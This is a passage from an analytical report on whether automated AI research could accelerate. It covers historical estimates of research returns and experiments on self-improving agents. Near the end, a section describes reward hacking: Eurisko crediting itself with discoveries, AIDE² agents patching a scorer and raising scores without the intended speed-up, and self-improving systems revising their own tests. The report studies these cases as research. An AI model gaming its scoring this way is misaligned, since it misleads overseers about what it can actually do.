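We can make a first estimate of r, the returns to research effort, without waiting for AI researchers, because some fields have decent records of how much effort people put into past research and how much progress they made.

### Steady progress from a growing workforce

Bloom and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) starts from an equation in which a technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher produces. Research budgets pay for equipment as well as people, so Bloom and colleagues divide total research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers and treat the result as the effective number of researchers.

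The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or grew by about 35 per cent a year. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold over the same period while the growth rate stayed about the same, so each researcher's contribution to growth must have fallen 18-fold, or by about 7 per cent a year. Research productivity also fell in agriculture and medicine. In the US economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, yet productivity grows more slowly than it did then.

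Falling research productivity is strong evidence that discoveries get harder, but not that feedback would be too weak to make up for it. Over 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. For the US economy, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* quotes an r of about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues and gets 0.25 from its own replication. Research productivity fell in both cases, but r was far above the threshold of 1 for chips and far below it for the wider economy.

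An r of 5 did not make chip progress explosive, because people still did most of the research. That figure would also be too high for a loop that adds only researchers. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that spending also covers equipment, and that increasing labour alone brings lower returns than increasing everything.

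The economist Michael Kremer looked at a much longer record in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). In his model, everyone is equally likely to invent something and anyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to population. For most of history, better technology increased the population rather than income per person. Population should therefore also have grown at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is the ε = 2 case from the first section. Kremer's population estimates go back a million years and fit this pattern fairly well until the 1960s.

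He also found a kind of natural experiment in the rising seas that separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By about 1500 they had, with the Old World first and the Americas second, while the people of Flinders Island had died out.

Kremer's results are compatible with those of Bloom and colleagues, because ideas may have been getting harder to find in his period too. Growth still sped up because inventions made it possible to feed more people, which increased the number of potential inventors. This loop broke in the twentieth century, when richer families had fewer children and the number of researchers grew largely for other reasons, such as wider education. Early population figures are partly guesswork, and Hanson interprets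 a similar record as a few separate jumps. Still, Kremer's work is decent evidence that a loop between ideas and people can accelerate for a very long time and then stop when one link changes, though it provides little evidence about r for software.

### What earlier tools did for software research

Programmers have been building second-order tools since the 1950s. A high-level language lets them write one line, which a compiler translates, where machine code needs many. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), the software engineer Fred Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He thought this would be hard to repeat because the languages had already removed much of the work that came from the machine, such as keeping track of registers, but programmers still had to decide what a program should do. Machine-learning libraries later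 brought a similar gain by automating the calculation of gradients.

The workforce kept growing anyway. Forethought notes that employment in US programming jobs rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of computer science bachelor's degrees rose about 25-fold. Most programmers work on products, so this doesn't prove that improving algorithms required all those people. But the tools clearly didn't remove the need for a growing workforce.

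Forethought compares growth of about 7 per cent a year in the number of programmers with the efficiency gains found in a survey of algorithms for many kinds of problem. On large problems, the median family of algorithms became 28 per cent more efficient each year, which would make r about 4. But close to half the families hardly improved, and the number of programmers is a poor measure of research on algorithms. Forethought treats this estimate with particular caution.

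Another reason not to add the benefit of such tools to a historical estimate is that β measures the combined effect of existing knowledge on the next discovery, including the effect of any tools that came out of that knowledge. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency makes the remaining improvements three times as hard to find, but also gives researchers tools that make them 1.5 times as productive. The next doubling then takes twice as much effort, so β is 1. An r estimated from past software research therefore already includes much of what compilers and libraries contributed, but it doesn't include the effect of a tool that can replace the researchers.

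### The first estimates for AI software

When research effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort. If efficiency doubles every 12 months and the number of researchers doubles every 18 months, r is 1.5. This calculation requires measurements of both rates, but it doesn't require an AI system to do any research.

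Most estimates for AI build on *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. Their best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how many rating points each update adds. Erdil and his co-authors convert these points into the extra computing time that would have brought the same improvement. They measure research effort by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. They estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, which is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold.

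For each of the other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing on the subject. They started from a broad range of possible values for r and updated it on this single data point. The table shows the central estimates, as Forethought reports them.

| Field | What improved | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r |
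|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | computing time needed for a given strength | tests of proposed changes | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | speed of solving problems | authors | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | computing power needed for training | authors | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | amount of experience needed | authors | 1.6 |
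| Satisfiability (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | speed of solving problems | authors | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but none is clearly above it. In computer vision, for example, the 5th percentile is 0.8 and the 95th is 2.4. Each field also has only one data point, so the model's fit can't be checked. Epoch AI therefore puts more weight on chess, which has the best data and the lowest estimate. But chess programs are narrow, and most modern AI research has little in common with adjusting one.

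The theory also needs a measure of how many AI researchers a laboratory can run, but the figures for vision and reinforcement learning measure how efficiently a system can learn, which is related but not the same. A method that halves the compute needed to train a system doesn't necessarily halve the compute needed to run it.

### From 1.4 to 1.2 by way of 4

In its first report, Forethought adjusts these estimates to include gains they miss. Better prompting and fine-tuning (further training for particular kinds of task) might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore 1 to 4, which it lowers to about 0.5 to 2 if the supply of hardware is fixed.

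Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, sets out a similar calculation step by step. In this calculation, r describes the returns to thinking alone, with the computing power for experiments held constant.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | record of computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it | cheaper training also allows more capable systems | 2.8 |
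| Raise it by 45% | fine-tuning, prompting and tools bring further gains | 4 |
| Cut it by a quarter | computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply it by 9/16 | researchers can no longer find easy discoveries at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. The doubling is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. The factor of 9/16 comes from two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency had a doubling time of nine months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found a doubling time of 16 months. The last step assumes that software can become about ten billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits, that r falls evenly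 with each tenfold improvement, and that three of these improvements will have happened by 2030.

The final figure is close to the starting one only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The estimate of r would be about 0.6 without the doubling for capability, and about 2.1 with the doubling but without the 9/16 adjustment. Both adjustments address real problems, so neither should be dropped, but reasonable disagreement about either is enough to move the estimate across the threshold.

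Davidson and Houlden allow for this with a range from a third of their median to three times it, or 0.4 to 3.6. They spread probability evenly over this range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58 per cent of it above 1. Their roughly 60 per cent chance of acceleration comes from this calculation, so it reflects their judgement about the range rather than a past frequency. It also covers only the initial period after AI takes over all the research. At the median r of 1.2, progress would speed up at first and then slow down once efficiency had improved by a few factors of ten.

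### Newer estimates and different yardsticks

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025 with newer counts of published work. Their central estimates are about 1.2 for reinforcement learning, 1.3 for computer vision and 1.9 for language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90 per cent intervals as 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning, 0.7 to 2.1 for vision and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and it accounts for statistical uncertainty but not for the chance that papers are the wrong thing to count.

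Chan and colleagues use these results to project the pace of AI progress after full automation. They average the estimates for the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assume that the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast in about a year and a half, provided that r stays the same and nothing else slows progress.

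The date of the tenfold speed-up depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make about 2.6 times as much progress, although most models of research assume that λ is at most 1. If both λ and β were half as large, r would be the same, but the speed-up would take over two and a half years. Growth rates from a steady period give a much better estimate of the ratio than of either parameter alone.

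Tadepalli's 2026 estimate uses the growth of staff at leading AI companies instead of publications, and tries to measure the cost of running AI systems, which matters more directly for the number of AI researchers. He combines four measures of efficiency, because the best-suited one relies on a small set of open models over a short period. The table shows what r would be if each were correct on its own and research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, his baseline. (The last column divides logarithmic growth rates, so that doubling twice counts as twice as much growth as doubling once.)

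| Measure of efficiency | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training improvements for language models that work equally well at every scale | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |

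Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first measure and a sixth to each of the others, and gets an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In his simulations, learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all his other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

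The estimate of r also depends on the choice of denominator. The number of research and engineering staff across the sector grows by only about 23 per cent a year, and dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by this rate would raise r to about 4.4. Counting computing power for experiments as part of research effort would instead lower r to about 0.8. Staff at leading companies are probably closer to the work that matters than staff across the sector, but those companies also use ideas from elsewhere.

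### Whether thinking can replace experiments

All these estimates come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. If AI systems supplied much more thinking on a fixed number of chips, progress would depend on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated this from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

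Whitfill and Wu infer the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from how companies respond to prices. For example, if companies use 2.6 per cent more computing power per researcher when computing power becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, the elasticity is 2.6. Whitfill and Wu collected staff numbers, wages, rental prices for chips and estimates of the computing power each company used for training.

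They get an elasticity of 2.58 when research effort depends on total computing power, and −0.10 when it depends on the number of experiments using models close to the size of the leading ones. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first result suggests that plenty of thinking could make up for a lack of chips, while the second suggests that it could hardly help.

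The two results differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose. As computing power got cheaper relative to wages, companies bought far more of it per employee, as if they were substituting it for labour. But the leading models grew so quickly that the cost of a single experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, as we would expect if they couldn't do without large experiments.

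The data are too weak to decide between these readings. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate is also unreliable, because calculating the price of computing power differently lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89, below the important threshold of 1.

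### Gains that came with larger models

Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from the improvement in AI performance that growth in computing power doesn't explain. This works if a better algorithm saves the same share of computing power at every scale. If an algorithm works much better in large models, researchers will attribute to better algorithms some of the improvement that came from more computing power.

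*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and others, estimated that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern language model and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance.

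Most of the improvements saved less than half the computing power. They also overlapped, since multiplying their separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the complete modern version was only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after allowing generously for improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales.

Much of the missing progress seems to come from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In one comparison, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that processes text one piece at a time, needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach one level of performance and about 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the largest computing budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. So even if nobody had improved the transformer,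 its measured advantage would have kept growing as companies trained larger models.

A second change had a similar effect. In 2022, researchers found that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Correcting this saved more computing power in larger models. Together, the transformer and this correction account for 88 per cent of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gain is about 2.6-fold over 11 years, which is why r is so low in the last row of the table above.

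These results come from models with fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the figures for larger models are extrapolations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also used data from published models to test whether newer algorithms benefit more from scale, and found only a negligible effect. The experiments seem more convincing on this point because they change one thing at a time, whereas published models differ in many ways at once. But the size of the effect at the scale of today's leading models is much less certain.

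Scale-dependent progress also wouldn't necessarily stop on a fixed number of chips. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the gain at a fixed budget may be larger when the budget is larger. A laboratory with an enormous fixed budget could still benefit greatly from a new design that suits this scale. But it would miss the additional gains that older inventions bring as budgets grow, which the historical estimates of r include. An r of 0.1 is therefore too pessimistic for such a laboratory, while an estimate that credits all the progress to research effort is probably too optimistic.

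Some of the progress may have come from better training data rather than better algorithms, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of it might have. AI researchers could speed up this kind of progress if they can select or create better data themselves, as they can in programming, where a computer can check the results. This would be harder in fields where better data require people or laboratory work.

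### Objections from people who made the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think their own estimates rest on poor data. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, transformers use residual connections, which let information bypass parts of a network and owe a lot to computer vision research. But counting every computer vision paper would include much unrelated work. Counting only staff at AI companies leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

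The measures of progress are also weak, because most fields have only an average growth rate, and the estimates have to assume that progress was steady. AI progress may have sped up with models trained to reason through problems before answering, and an average would hide that change. If so, a high recent growth rate could be the temporary effect of one good idea or the beginning of a faster trend.

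Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research effort at AI companies directly. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. With training efficiency improving about threefold a year, their estimate of r is just below 1.

Those weights matter even more for an explosion on a fixed number of chips. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, only the one-third of research effort that comes from thinking can grow with efficiency, so r would have to be above 3. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter to account for the same problem, partly because growing budgets had not allowed more experiments at the scale of the leading models anyway. If they had cut it by two-thirds, their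 final estimate would have been about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Much of the disagreement about acceleration is therefore about how much experiments matter, which the history of algorithms alone can't settle.

Ho and Whitfill favour new experiments over further analysis of the same records. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group discovers. If researchers with a tenth of the computing power found nearly as many useful improvements, a fixed supply of chips would be less of an obstacle. They also suggest training models with different combinations of old and new algorithms and data, to see which part of the progress came from each, and checking how often improvements found in small models still work in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have done some of this in their experiments, but testing at the scale of the leading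 models would require a leading company's budget.

### From human researchers to AI researchers

The difficulty of the remaining problems should carry over from people to AI systems reasonably well. If people have already found the easy ways to train an image classifier, AI systems will have only harder ones left to find. But beta also reflects human limits, such as the years it takes to learn a growing field, and AI systems may not share these. Lambda is even less certain to carry over. Thousands of copies of one system might have the same ideas and duplicate more work than people do, or they might share results so well that they duplicate less.

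Human researchers also didn't become much more intelligent as their field advanced, whereas improvements in AI software could produce better researchers as well as more of them. Chan and colleagues note that this could raise the effective r above its historical value if one excellent researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can. There is no past example to measure, because no earlier improvement in algorithms increased its discoverers' abilities nearly as much.

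The estimates also cover only a small range of research effort. At the growth rates Tadepalli uses, research staff at the leading companies doubled fewer than four times between late 2022 and the end of 2025. With an r of 1.2, a millionfold improvement in efficiency would require about 17 doublings of cumulative research effort. Economists have mostly tested Jones's equation on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, so even a precise estimate of today's r would be a much better guide to the first few doublings than to the last.

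## Experiments on systems that improve their own improver

Experiments on small self-improving programs can show what happens when a discovery makes its discoverer more capable, which the record of past research can't. They need fewer resources than a whole research programme, so researchers can rerun them with one part of the self-improvement loop switched off.

### The test for recursive gain

An experiment shows recursive gain only if the improved system is better than its predecessor at making the next improvement, with equal resources and on tasks that were not used to tune it. A rising score alone does not show this. The gain also has to continue over several rounds, since a single success might not be repeated.

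Sunehag sets two conditions for each round. The old system must have helped make the new one, so that changing some part of the old system would have changed the result. The new system must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work and information. He counts human effort and machine computation separately, because an AI tool can save researchers' time while total computation rises.

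His simplest example is a program that looks up words in an unordered catalogue. It sorts entries into groups as it searches and keeps the groups, so later searches take less work. If someone reverses the first split from one round, the next round takes as much work as that round did, so the saving must have come from the program's earlier work. If every improvement is the same size, such savings can't continue forever. For example, if the first improvement takes 1,000 steps and each later one takes at least one step fewer than the one before, there can be at most 999 savings in a row.

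A system can pass this test in every generation without producing self-sustaining acceleration. For example, doubling efficiency might take 100 units of work, then 90, 85, 82.5 and so on, approaching 80. Each successor would beat its predecessor, but with fixed resources the growth rate would level off at a quarter above its starting value.

Most experiments use a simpler comparison. Researchers start an old and a new improver from the same agent, with the same budget, and see which produces the better successor. Liu and colleagues recommend this comparison in their survey of self-improving systems, along with fresh tasks and a separate account of the resources used to make the new improver. They warn that two improvers given the same number of attempts may use different amounts of resources.

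The two comparisons can give different results. Starting both improvers from the same agent shows whether the new one is better. In Sunehag's version, each system has to improve on itself, and the easy improvements may be gone by the time the new one starts. A new improver can therefore beat its predecessor from the same starting point but make less progress when improving on itself than its predecessor did a round earlier.

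### Eurisko and DreamCoder

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His previous program, AM, used a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, to explore elementary mathematics. AM did well at first, but its heuristics suited the simple concepts it started with much better than the ones it reached later. Eurisko stored heuristics in the same format as the concepts they worked on, so one heuristic could specialise, generalise or combine others.

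Eurisko's control program stayed fixed, and Lenat chose its subjects and weeded out poor results. With his help, it designed the fleets that won a national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982, under changed rules. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to the close match between mathematics and Lisp, AM's programming language. A small change to a short Lisp function often produced another meaningful mathematical function. Heuristics required much longer programs, and small changes to those mostly produced nonsense. Eurisko's format made heuristics shorter and easier to change, but people had to design a suitable format for each new subject, so the system did not automate the step that kept its search productive. It is unclear how much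 of Eurisko's success came from improving its own heuristics without an equal-budget comparison of early and late ones.

DreamCoder automated part of that missing step by building its own vocabulary of operations. Its library and neural network change from round to round, but the rules for searching, extending the library and training the network stay fixed. Ellis and colleagues tested it on text-editing problems from a programming competition that it had not trained on. It solved 3.7 per cent of them within ten minutes before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards. This is good evidence that learning made it better at solving problems, and the library also helps it find later abstractions. But people chose the tasks and the starting operations, and DreamCoder learned a separate library for each domain, so an abstraction learned in one domain did not speed up work in another.

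### A program that improves the program that improves programs

Language models can make sensible changes to long programs, which removes much of Eurisko's difficulty. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) used this ability to build a very direct version of the recursion. Their improver is a short program that takes some code and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score.

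The improver is code, so it can take its own code as input. Its score is then the average result it achieves on a set of ordinary programming tasks. In each round, the improver rewrites itself to produce the next round's improver. The language model, the tasks and the limits on computation stay fixed.

The main task was to recover a hidden rule from noisy strings of ten binary digits. Average performance on new instances improved over one to three rounds with GPT-4 as the language model, but got worse with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. The same loop can therefore improve or worsen performance, depending on the quality of the changes the model proposes.

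Zelikman and colleagues then tested a successful improver from the fourth round on five tasks they had not used to develop it.

| Task | Score with the original improver | Score with the fourth-round improver |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing strings on a grid | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network into two parts | 58.7% | 74.2% |
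| Finding the hidden rule without noise | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver got better at improving other programs, though by very different amounts. It is less clear that it got better at improving itself. Zelikman and colleagues note that a system can have one of these skills without the other, and they did not give the first and fourth improvers the same starting program to see which produced the better successor. They also chose an improver that had already done well, so the table doesn't show what a typical run would produce.

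### Learned learning rules and self-edited weights

The improver can also be a rule for changing a neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People normally write these rules, but in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a neural network as the rule. Many agents used this rule to learn different games, and an outer procedure adjusted the rule's network so that the agents would learn better.

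The resulting rule, DiscoRL, outperformed the best rules that people had designed on a standard set of Atari games. It also did well in environments that were not used to discover it, a kind of transfer that Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) mention in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. DiscoRL is a strong example of a second-order generalisation, because one learned method works for many learning problems. But people designed the outer procedure that discovered DiscoRL, and that procedure did not use DiscoRL to search for a successor.

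A language model can help change its own weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues gave a model a passage and had it write its own training material, such as a list of the passage's implications. They trained the model on this material, then asked it questions about the passage without showing it the text. An outer loop rewarded the model for material that led to better answers.

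The original model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training on material it wrote itself raised this to 39.7 per cent before any outer-loop training, and to 47.0 per cent after two rounds of the outer loop. The second increase was a gain in the improver, because the model had become better at writing its own training material, although the outer learning rule stayed fixed. Further rounds brought diminishing returns, and the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it absorbed new ones.

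Other systems use one model both to write training tasks and to solve them. SPADE, which Liu and colleagues describe, rewards the model for writing tasks near the limit of its current ability and updates the same weights for both roles. This helps keep the model supplied with suitable practice, which might otherwise run out. But the model can become much better at its tasks while the rules people set for choosing and applying updates stay the same.

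### The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) described a coding agent that edits its own code and tests the result, rather than proving that each change helps, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would. The agent could change its tools, instructions and workflow, but the underlying language model, the benchmarks and the rule for choosing which earlier agents to modify stayed fixed.

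The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, because a weak version sometimes leads to a strong one later. Over 80 attempts in about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent gave itself more precise editing tools and learned to produce several solutions to a problem and choose between them.

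These gains carried over to other tests and models. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. When both agents ran on a newer language model, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

Zhang and Hu's team also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, and it ended below the version in which improved agents made the changes. This is evidence of a recursive gain in coding, where modifying an agent is similar to the test tasks. It doesn't show that the agents became better improvers in general.

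*Hyperagents* tests the more general skill with a measure called improvement@50. Zhang and colleagues freeze an improver, give it a starting agent, and let it produce up to 50 new agents for a task. They then choose the best agent on one held-out set of problems and measure its gain over the starting agent on another.

The experiment compared the original improver with improvers that had developed on the tasks of reviewing research papers and designing rewards for simulated robots. It compared them on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems.

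| What the researchers carried over from earlier runs | Typical gain after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Only the agent that does the task | 0.10 |
| Only the improver | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is some of the clearest evidence that improvements to an improver can carry over to a new field. The carried-over improvers had learned to record which changes worked and to store plans for later attempts. Improvers from the Darwin Gödel Machine, which people had customised by hand for the earlier tasks, produced a typical gain of zero in the new field.

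The size of the gain should be treated with caution, though, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its grades in the required format, and an improver could gain a lot just by fixing this. In a longer test of 200 attempts, with the improvers free to keep changing themselves, runs that began with a carried-over improver reached 0.64 and runs from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The carried-over improver seems to have provided a head start that runs from scratch could mostly make up.

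### Eight days of AIDE²

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, applies a similar method to AI research. An inner agent tries to improve a piece of code, given a measure of the code's performance and a fixed sum of money to spend. Its tasks include training machine-learning models, solving planning puzzles and improving the instructions and tools of other agents. An outer agent reads the inner agent's results and rewrites that agent's code.

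The outer agent, both language models and the acceptance rule stayed fixed. The inner agent saw one set of scores while it worked, and the system used a private set to decide whether to keep each rewrite. Every version had the same budget for each task, so a version could only score higher by spending the money better.

In its main run, which lasted eight days, the system tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The average private grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

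The final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks that had not influenced the run. One of them involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a kind of problem absent from the original tasks. But an agent from the middle of the run did better than the final one on two of the four, so the later rewrites did not help on every benchmark.

Many of the changes were practical. The first agent always worked on its best solution so far and filled its prompts with everything it had tried. The final one divided its effort between several strategies and kept short summaries, which typically made its prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter. Shorter prompts cost less, so the agent could often try more ideas for the same money.

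So far, a fixed improver has made a better research agent. To find out whether the new agent was also a better improver, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They put the agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the engineers' agent, which had been in charge before. Each agent made 50 attempts to improve the same inner agent, and the researchers repeated this three times.

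The new agent's runs ended at an average of 0.780 and the other runs at 0.782. The new agent got close to its final level after about 20 attempts, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent. That would be a useful saving, but results varied too much between runs for Srikanth and colleagues to conclude that it was reliable, and more runs would have cost too much. The test found no clear recursive gain, but it was too small to rule one out.

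### Whether gains reach harder and different tasks

A self-improving agent can also get better at the tasks it practises on without getting better at much else. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six games and three methods of self-improvement. One adds to the agent's written advice, one rewrites its tools and surrounding code, and the third is Hyperagents. The underlying language model stayed fixed during each run.

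Across the 18 combinations of three methods and six games, scores improved in 16 on new instances of the same difficulty, in 14 on harder instances, and in 9 on a different game that relied mainly on the same ability. Agents that practised on one reasoning game improved at another, but practising on the second made all three slightly worse at the first. Some tests had only five tasks, so individual results may be due to chance, but we would expect the overall decline from 16 to 9 if part of each gain is specific to the practice tasks.

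This matters for recursion because each success changes the system that the improver has to work on, so its next job is always somewhat new, and the remaining problems are likely to be harder. Xu and colleagues also found that in 8 of the 18 combinations, agents did worse when they returned to an old task than they had the first time.

### Do the gains grow, hold or shrink?

Few experiments run long enough to show a clear trend, and in those that do, the gains mostly seem to shrink. The table compares the main systems.

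| System | Gains across rounds | Equal-terms test of the improver |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer | rising scores over three rounds with GPT-4, falling with weaker models | better at improving five new kinds of program, but not tested on improving itself |
| Self-Adapting Language Models | large at first, small after two rounds | better at writing its own training material |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | scores still rising late in an 80-attempt run, but tapering with a fixed improver | better in coding, no carry-over to grading mathematics |
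| Hyperagents | large head start after 50 attempts, no clear advantage after 200 | much better on a new task, from a starting score of zero |
| AIDE² | accepted rewrites further apart after the first two | inconclusive |

AIDE² accepted its first rewrite after two attempts and its second after another four. The next five took 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 attempts. Seven successes are too few to fit a curve, and the outer agent never changed, so these numbers don't measure the effect of feedback. They are what we would expect if a fixed improver used up the easy changes first.

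The most informative comparison comes from the system MetaRSI-v1, whose results Liu and colleagues report in their survey. Its developers started from the same system and continued with either the original improver or a revised one, under equal budgets. In the second stage, the revised improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. After five stages, the totals were 26.2 points with the revised improver and 20.7 with the original. With both improvers, however, each stage tended to add less than the one before.

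The revised improver's advantage also shrank, from 2.3 points in the second stage to an average of about one point in each of the remaining stages, for a total of 5.5 points. MetaRSI-v1 therefore shows a real recursive gain, but progress still slowed over these five stages because the gain did not make up for the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

Some of this slowdown could come from using test scores, which have to level off as they approach 100 per cent. We could avoid much of this problem by measuring how much money or computing power each version needs to reach the same score, which is closer to how researchers measure algorithmic efficiency.

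The slowdown may also have a deeper cause. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. A better editing tool might expand the set by making larger changes practical, but a better choice between existing strategies probably wouldn't.

### Gains that come from the scoring

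A self-improving system keeps whatever raises its score, so it will also keep changes that exploit mistakes in the scoring. Lenat found an early case in Eurisko, where one heuristic raised its rating by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for valuable discoveries, without contributing anything. In a recursive system, such an error can spread, because the program that benefits from it may produce the next version.

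Luck can also make an agent seem to have improved. Suppose that 100 versions of an agent are equally good and each has a 50 per cent chance of solving any task. If researchers test each version on 50 tasks, the best will typically score about 68 per cent. If they chose that version and reported its score, it would look like a large improvement, so they need a separate set of tasks for the final comparison.

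New tasks don't help if the scoring method is flawed. In AIDE², one scoring program crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but part of a higher grade could come from better scoring rather than better research. Another accepted change added a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the rule on other tasks, it never changed a choice.

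Better agents don't have to rely more on such flaws. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rate at which AIDE²'s agents raised their scores without achieving the intended speed-up fell from 55 to 32 per cent over the run. The system did not select for this directly, but its use of private scores probably made such tricks less rewarding.

A system that can revise its own tests is an even more difficult case. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that most self-improving agents rely on a fixed evaluator, and describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which develops its agents and evaluators together. Changing the tests could keep them useful as the agents improve and the old tests become too easy. But scores might then rise because the new tests are easier, so Liu and colleagues recommend checking the evaluator against an independent reference.

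### What checking costs

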